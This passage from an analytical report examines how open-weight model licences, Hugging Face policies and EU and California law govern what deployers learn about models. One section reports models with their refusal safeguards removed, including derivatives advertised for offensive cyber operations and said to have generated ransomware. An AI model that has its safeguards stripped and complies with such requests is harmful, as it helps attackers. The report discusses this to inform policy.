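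The same doubt makes the missing licence texts less alarming. If nobody owns the weights, a deployer can copy them without permission, even if the Apache text is missing. Jewitt and colleagues instead treat models as software whose licence conditions courts will enforce. If a court ruled that copyright protects weights, use restrictions would become stronger and incomplete permissive licences riskier.

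### Finding a breach

To enforce a licence, a developer also has to find out that somebody has broken its terms. A company that runs a closed model on its own servers can look for abuse and close abusers' accounts. Once people have downloaded an open-weight model, the developer usually can't see what they do with it.

Tools for checking whether users obey these terms are "severely lacking", according to McDuff and colleagues. Software that scans code can detect that the messaging tool uses Llama, but it can't tell whether the reminders, which are on the debt company's computers and the debtors' phones, amount to harassment. Large developers may be able to afford some monitoring, but a university group probably can't.

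Scanners can also misclassify licence terms. Moonshot released its Kimi K2 model under a modified MIT licence. AboutCode's *Moonshot AI Modified MIT 2025*, an entry in the licence database for ScanCode, lists that licence as "Permissive", but Chae and colleagues classed modified MIT licences as partially restrictive. A company that relied on the database category could overlook any terms Moonshot added.

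McDuff and colleagues suggest fingerprinting, which gives a model a hidden response that reveals its origin, and watermarking, which leaves a detectable pattern in its output. Either might show that a suspicious message came from Llama, but somebody would still have to obtain the message and decide whether it was harassment. They also propose a public place to report violations, which could work better here because people who receive threatening messages have a reason to complain.

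They also expect some developers to train models to fail at forbidden tasks. This restriction would be part of the weights, so it wouldn't depend on anybody copying a licence. But it would work against threatening reminders only if the model could tell them from polite ones, and later fine-tuning might weaken it.

### What unenforceable terms can still do

Whether the licence terms arrive matters more to a deployer who intends to comply than whether a court would enforce them. Henderson and Lemley accept that terms can influence people without a lawsuit. Companies may obey to avoid an expensive case that they would probably win, and research suggests that people feel bound by contracts even when the law wouldn't enforce them. Henderson and Lemley have also seen AI companies threaten to enforce their terms, and they add that some narrow bans may be enforceable against users who actually agreed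 to them.

Chae and colleagues make a related argument that use policies can establish shared standards of conduct where legal action is impractical. This works only if people know about the policy, so the argument is plausible for Llama's terms, which users have to accept, but weak for Qwen's, which they may never see.

Use restrictions may also affect whether a developer releases a model at all. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) credits responsible AI licences with enabling the release of models such as BLOOM while banning uses such as surveillance and disinformation. If the developer would otherwise have kept the model private, the licence could have done some good even if nobody enforces it. The four developers McDuff and colleagues interviewed described this tension, but four interviews can't show how many models would otherwise have stayed private.

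Henderson and Lemley would prefer legislators to ban harmful uses directly. A law against harassment applies to the debt company whether it got its model from Meta or from a stranger's ungated copy. They also worry that terms of use discourage good-faith research. The policy for Llama 3.2 forbids users to circumvent its safety measures and makes no exception for research. A company that takes the policy seriously might hesitate to try jailbreaks on its own product before launch, although it needs the results to judge whether the product is safe.

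## What hubs and laws require to be passed on

A hub can set conditions for hosting a model's weights even if it doesn't hold copyright in them. Hugging Face could require uploaders to describe a model's known failures before it publishes the model, or show a warning before every download, but it does neither. Governments can also make developers disclose information. The European Union and California have begun to do so, but their strictest requirements apply to models far larger than the ones people download most.

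### What Hugging Face leaves to the uploader

Uploaders can leave out the licence as well as the model card. Chae and colleagues found no explicit licence for 75 of the 500 most-downloaded models.

Hugging Face has sometimes proposed to do more of the documentation itself. Its *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3* lists measures the company was taking, one of which was to "robustly document our most-downloaded models" with cards on social impacts, biases and unsuitable uses. Because downloads are so concentrated, this could help many deployers with little effort, but about a quarter of the top 500 models still seem to have documentation that doesn't cover safety.

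| Measure | Who usually decides | What a deployer gets from it |
|---|---|---|
| Model card | The uploader | Whatever the uploader chose to write |
| Licence and base model fields | The uploader | A licence label and a link to the parent model |
| Gate | The uploader | Conditions to accept before downloading the files |
| "Not for all audiences" tag | The uploader | A message to click through before reading the card |
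| Content policy | Hugging Face | Fewer harmful models on the hub, but no information about the rest |

The tag is meant to spare visitors violent or sexual content they didn't ask for. According to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks online platforms' terms, the message appears on the model's page, so an engineer who loads the model in code presumably never sees it.

A gate is harder to miss, but only the employee who accepts its conditions has to see them. The uploader sets those conditions and doesn't have to mention anything the model does badly.

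### What the content policy forbids

Hugging Face rewrote its content policy in June 2023. *Announcing our new Community Policy* (2023) calls consent a core value and says the company will encourage users and repository authors to settle conflicts themselves, "intervening only when necessary".

The policy does contain firm bans. ConductAtlas' *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions* quotes one on content "designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems or devices" and lists another on content that attempts to generate malicious code. Users also may not reward people for manipulating the hub's figures, for example by giving gifts in exchange for likes. This rule protects deployers who shortlist models by likes, if Hugging Face can detect the exchange.

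When somebody breaks the rules, Hugging Face can remove the content, lower its ranking or suspend the account. Deployers don't learn from any of these actions what was wrong with the model. A takedown also removes the page where a warning could have appeared, while copies that people have already downloaded keep working.

Anyone can report a Hugging Face repository through a menu on its page, giving the reason as an ethical problem, a legal problem, a fault or something else. Hugging Face's *Moderation* explains that the report then opens a public discussion. So a complaint about a model's behaviour can also warn visitors who open the discussion area.

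Copyright owners have a more formal route, described in ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*. The owner sends a takedown notice, the uploader can object, and the owner then has 14 US business days to take legal action. Hugging Face publishes the notices it receives. A deployer who reports a dangerous flaw through the report menu has no comparable timetable.

GitHub has a similar ban on tools for making sexual images of people without their consent, child abuse material and extremist propaganda. Its wording is broader and covers projects that "encourage, promote, support, or suggest" such uses as well as those designed for them. GitHub looks at a project in context, including how its makers configure and market it. This makes it harder to escape the ban by adding a "for research only" label, but takes more staff time than checking a label.

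A model banned from one hub can still be available on another. Civitai, a site for sharing image models, banned models of real people in May 2025 under pressure from payment companies. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reported that July that Civitai users had organised to save the models and moved them to Hugging Face.

### Pressure from regulators

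Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety (2025), announced in November that Hugging Face had changed its terms after the regulator raised concerns. Before uploading a model, users must now take steps to minimise the risk that others will use it to make child sexual exploitation material or pro-terror material. If Hugging Face learns that someone has broken this rule, it must act or eSafety could seek penalties of up to A$49.5 million.

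This is a duty to prevent harm, so an uploader could meet it by filtering the training data without writing anything on the card. Its effect also depends on Hugging Face finding breaches. In July 2026, eight months after the announcement, the research group AI Forensics reported on nine image-editing tools on the hub. Seven of them made fake nude images without any need to bypass safeguards, according to OECD's *Hugging Face AI Models Used for Generating Non-Consensual Deepfake Nudes* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents. The new terms may have kept some such tools off the hub, but evidently not all of them.

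The European Commission told MLex, a regulatory news service, that it was examining those findings. The EU has since adopted a ban, effective 2 December 2026, on AI systems that generate explicit content without the consent of the people shown, or child sexual abuse material. Gao (2026) reported the ban in the Chinese business press, in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*. A hub that only hosts the model behind such a system may argue that the ban does not apply to it.

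### Models with their safeguards removed

The clearest recent test of the content policy concerns language models that no longer refuse harmful requests, which uploaders label "abliterated", "uncensored" or "heretic". *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), an article in the AI news publication *Transformer*, reported that the hub held more than 6,500 of them in July and that many remained in November.

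Those 6,500 are about 0.2% of the models on the hub, and most of them may not break any rules. The policy forbids content designed for unauthorised access or malicious code, and removing a model's refusals doesn't show that anyone designed it for either. In early October, however, Hugging Face took down a version of GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for offensive cyber operations.

The same uploader still offered another gated version of GLM-5.3 with its safeguards removed, and claimed it refused only 7.5% of harmful requests. A different uploader described a GLM-5.3 derivative as "built for offensive cybersecurity" and claimed to have tested it by generating ransomware. Hugging Face did not tell Stokel-Walker why it had removed one model and left others like it up.

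If Hugging Face had acted only on what uploaders say about their models, it should also have removed the derivative advertised for attacks. Staff may not have seen it, or may have been reviewing it. But a deployer can't assume that a model complies with the content policy just because Hugging Face still hosts it. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping* described an earlier case in which the company took down several models that imitated China's president but kept similar ones of Joe Biden.

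Critics of hosting such models worry about how many people can get them. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, called the hub "a natural magnet for the bad guys". He accepts that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but he thinks giving everyone a finished model is very different. George Kurtz, who runs the security company CrowdStrike, pointed out that open-weight models are now nearly as good as the best closed ones. In Anthropic's tests in September, GLM-5.3 exploited known browser weaknesses in 12% of attempts, and a version without its safety restrictions complied with every harmful request in a separate set of tests.

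Philipp Emanuel Weidmann develops a tool for removing models' safeguards, which he calls "censorship". He says a model without them is just "an answering machine". People can have good reasons for wanting such a model, for example to analyse malicious software. Andrew Arditi, whose research helped make these models possible, told Stokel-Walker he felt "a bit torn".

Weidmann's argument works for models offered as general tools, but not for one advertised as a way to attack computers. Woodward's argument is about how easily people can get the models, and Anthropic's tests don't show how often people have used copies from the hub in real attacks. Both men could probably accept a rule against models marketed for crime, since it would not affect most of the 6,500.

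For an honest deployer, these labels are unusually good safety information. A company that wants a polite customer-service assistant can tell from the name alone that the model is unsuitable, and the uploader's figure of a 7.5% refusal rate is more specific than most risk sections. But if Hugging Face mainly removes models whose uploaders describe them frankly, other uploaders will learn to choose vaguer names, and deployers will know less about what the models do.

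### Nvidia's planned purchase

In September, Nvidia's chief executive announced that the chipmaker had agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion (Huang, 2026, *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*). The purchase is not complete, although some reports say it is. EconoTimes reported on 4 December that it still needed clearance from regulators (*Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal*, 2026). The US Justice Department is asking whether the deal would give Nvidia control of "a fundamental distribution point for AI", according to Stan (2026, *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*).

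Huang promised that the hub would stay open to models from every developer and wouldn't require Nvidia's hardware. He also said that Nvidia could help improve safety and model evaluation, but gave no details. He announced no change to the content policy, and ConductAtlas had recorded none by 21 October.

Nvidia is also the largest contributor of open models and data to the hub, with more than 500 models. After the purchase, it would decide which models to rank lower and which safety results to display, while competing with other developers there. Deployers would have reason to watch whether Nvidia holds its own models to the same standard of documentation.

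### What the EU makes developers hand over

The EU's AI Act requires more than Hugging Face asks for. *Article 53*(1)(b) applies to providers of general-purpose AI models, meaning the companies or people who develop a model that can do many different tasks and put it on the European market. They must keep up-to-date documentation available to anyone who intends to build the model into an AI system. The documentation must give the reader "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model.

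The Act calls these readers downstream providers. It uses "deployer" for an organisation that uses a finished AI system, which can confuse people used to the ordinary meaning. Article 53(1)(b) would entitle the programmer who built the free messaging tool to the model's documentation, but not the debt company that installed it to send payment reminders.

The annex listing the minimum contents, as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 12*, begins with the tasks the model is meant for, the kinds of system it suits, and "the acceptable use policies applicable". The European Commission's *General FAQ* also lists technical specifications, instructions for integration, and information about where the training data came from and how the developer selected it.

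The requirements therefore explicitly include limits on use, but not known failures or evaluation results, although a developer could hardly explain a model's limitations without mentioning them. The phrase "good understanding" might require something like the warning about summaries that lose the end of a long document. But a developer could equally argue that a general disclaimer is enough, and trade secret protection gives it another reason to withhold details.

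Developers can use a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. Its Model Documentation Form marks which information is for the EU's AI Office, which for national authorities and which for downstream providers. A standard form should make models easier to compare. But developers can keep the completed form separate from the model card, so an engineer on Hugging Face may still need to ask for it.

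### The open-source exemption

Most models on a hub will probably escape this duty. The Commission's FAQ lists three conditions for an exemption:

- The licence must be free and open-source, allowing people to access, use, modify and distribute the model, and the developer must not make money from it.
- The weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model must be public.
- The model must not pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic calculations that computers perform on numbers.

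A developer who meets all three needn't prepare documentation for downstream providers or the authorities, but must still adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Copyright owners still get this information, but engineers lose the legal right to be told when the model fails. The Commission reasons that open models support research and are already transparent. The weights are public, but engineers can't learn how a model fails by reading them.

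The exemption was still in force after the EU amended the Act this year, according to the European Commission's *Article 53*, which gives the text as of 27 July 2026.

Apache 2.0 plainly meets the licence condition. GLM-5.3's licence might not, because it subjects some large businesses to a security review. The condition could therefore have the odd effect of requiring documentation from developers that add such terms but not from those that allow every use.

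### Who counts as the developer of a modified model

The rules usually don't apply to someone who fine-tunes a model either. The Commission treats a modifier as a provider only if the modification significantly changes what the model can do or its systemic risk, according to guidelines quoted by PYMNTS. In practice, the Commission looks at whether the modification used more than one-third of the computing used to train the original. Even then, the modifier has to document only the changes and the new training data.

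This spares hobbyists a lot of paperwork, but the amount of computing a modification takes is a poor measure of how much it changes a model's safety. Compression takes a tiny fraction of the computing used in training, yet it made some models refuse harmful requests far less often in Kadadekar's tests. The Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines, although they aren't legally binding and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

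### California's law

Chae and colleagues note that California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) applies to models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. This threshold is ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

Under the law as passed in 2025, the developer of such a model must publish a report when releasing it, including the model's intended uses and any general restrictions on use. The largest developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risks, such as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. The report is public, so deployers can read it without being customers. But most deployers' problems, such as a model that invents legal citations or mishandles CVs, are unlikely to cause a catastrophe in this sense.

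### Three cases

Suppose a company releases two open-weight language models under Apache 2.0 in Europe and California in December 2026. One has 400 billion parameters and the other 9 billion. The company trained both on 15 trillion tokens of text and makes no money from either. A hobbyist then fine-tunes the smaller model on 10 million tokens of customer-service conversations.

A common estimate for the computing used in training is six operations per parameter for every token:

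C ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

For the large model, this gives 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations. That is above the EU's threshold for systemic risk, so the open-source exemption doesn't apply. The company has to provide documentation to downstream providers, test the model against deliberate attacks, assess and reduce systemic risks, and report serious incidents. It may try to persuade the Commission that the model doesn't pose systemic risks. SB 53 doesn't apply, because the model would need nearly three times as much computing to reach California's threshold.

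Training the small model took about 8.1 × 10²³ operations. The Commission generally treats a language model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations, so the Act covers the small model, but the exemption removes the duty to inform downstream providers.

For the hobbyist, the size of the model cancels out, so only the amounts of text matter. The threshold for counting as a provider is one-third of 15 trillion tokens, or 5 trillion. The hobbyist used 10 million, which is 1/500,000 of that threshold.

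| | Large model | Small model | Hobbyist's fine-tune |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training computing (operations) | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | 8.1 × 10²³ | 5.4 × 10¹⁷ |
| EU: documentation for downstream providers | Yes | No, exempt | No |
| EU: copyright policy and training-data summary | Yes | Yes | No |
| EU: risk assessment and adversarial tests | Yes | No | No |
| California: public report under SB 53 | No | No | No |

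If the company sold the small model or released it only for non-commercial use, it would lose the exemption and have to document the model for downstream providers. The hobbyist's position wouldn't change.

Half of the downloads that Longpre and colleagues counted in 2025 were of models with no more than about 406 million parameters. Even training a model of that size on 15 trillion tokens would take only about 3.7 × 10²² operations, well below the level at which the Commission usually considers a model general-purpose. That threshold is only a guide, but for roughly half of all downloads, European law probably gives the deployer no right to documentation from the model's developer.

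The EU's and California's duties to assess and report serious risks apply mainly to models above the two high thresholds. The EU's duty to inform downstream providers starts much lower, and most open-weight models fall outside it because of the exemption rather than the threshold. Chae and colleagues therefore go slightly too far when they describe the EU's and California's disclosure rules as mainly for models above the two high thresholds.

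### Enforcement so far

Developers of new models have had to comply with the EU's rules since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Developers of models already on the market have until 2 August 2027 to comply. A company that still relies on a model from 2024 may therefore have to wait for the model's documentation, even if no exemption applies.

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Thorough documentation could cost developers little compared with a fine that large. But the Commission unit that evaluates models had only 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

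The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model developers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that they are more demanding than their title, "Simple request for information", suggests. He had found the office very cooperative until then. The office now seems to expect developers to have their documents ready.

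Companies that build on a model can also complain to the AI Office, which has opened a reporting channel for downstream providers. Gao explains that they can use it when a developer fails in its duties on documentation, copyright or security. The channel could become the most useful part of the system, because a company that asks for information and gets none knows what is missing. It won't help a company that doesn't realise it is entitled to ask, or one whose model is exempt.

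Downstream providers need a model's documentation partly to meet their own duties under the EU's AI Act. Some will have less reason to ask for it for now, because the EU has postponed the rules for certain high-risk systems until December 2027. The rules for high-risk AI in products that already have their own safety rules are postponed until August 2028, as Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reported.

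In the United States, the House chairmen's proposal to keep Chinese models out of federal contract work would limit which models some companies can choose, but it wouldn't give them more information about the models they can still use.

### Do prompts, required fields and click-through terms work?

Before Hugging Face or a government requires more documentation, it would help to know whether such requirements change anything. Most experiments so far have tested tools for writing or reading model cards rather than the effects of requirements.

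In 2023 Bhat and colleagues built DocML, a tool that reminded data scientists to fill in a model card, especially its ethics sections, while they were developing a model. A laboratory study suggested that it improved their documentation. In 2022 Crisan and colleagues tried interactive model cards, which let people explore the documentation and test the model on their own examples, and gathered feedback from 30 participants, some of them analysts with no training in machine learning. Both ideas address weaknesses of the ordinary card, but participants in a study know that somebody is interested in the documentation. Outside a study, a busy uploader may dismiss the reminder, and a busy deployer may never open a risk report like the ones Rao and colleagues gave participants in their trials.

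Most model cards that mention risks repeat other cards' wording. If Hugging Face made the risk section compulsory, many more people would probably paste in the same sentences, so the requirement might add text but no information. A narrower question could work better, such as "Have you repeated the base model's safety tests?", with "no" as an acceptable answer. Answering takes a few seconds, and a deployer can act on either answer.

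Click-through terms have even less evidence behind them. They can strengthen a developer's legal position, and they ensure that someone is shown the conditions. None of the studies of deployers discussed so far measured whether people who accept the terms read them, test more carefully or choose a different model.

Hugging Face is well placed to find out because it runs both the website and the most common software for loading models. It could ask half of new uploaders the narrow question, then compare the two halves by how many of their cards give a deployer something to check. It could also add a line naming the model's most serious known failure to the message that some users see when they load a model, and record how many then open the card. It would take longer to learn whether any of them built a safer product, since many companies copy a model once and never return to the hub.
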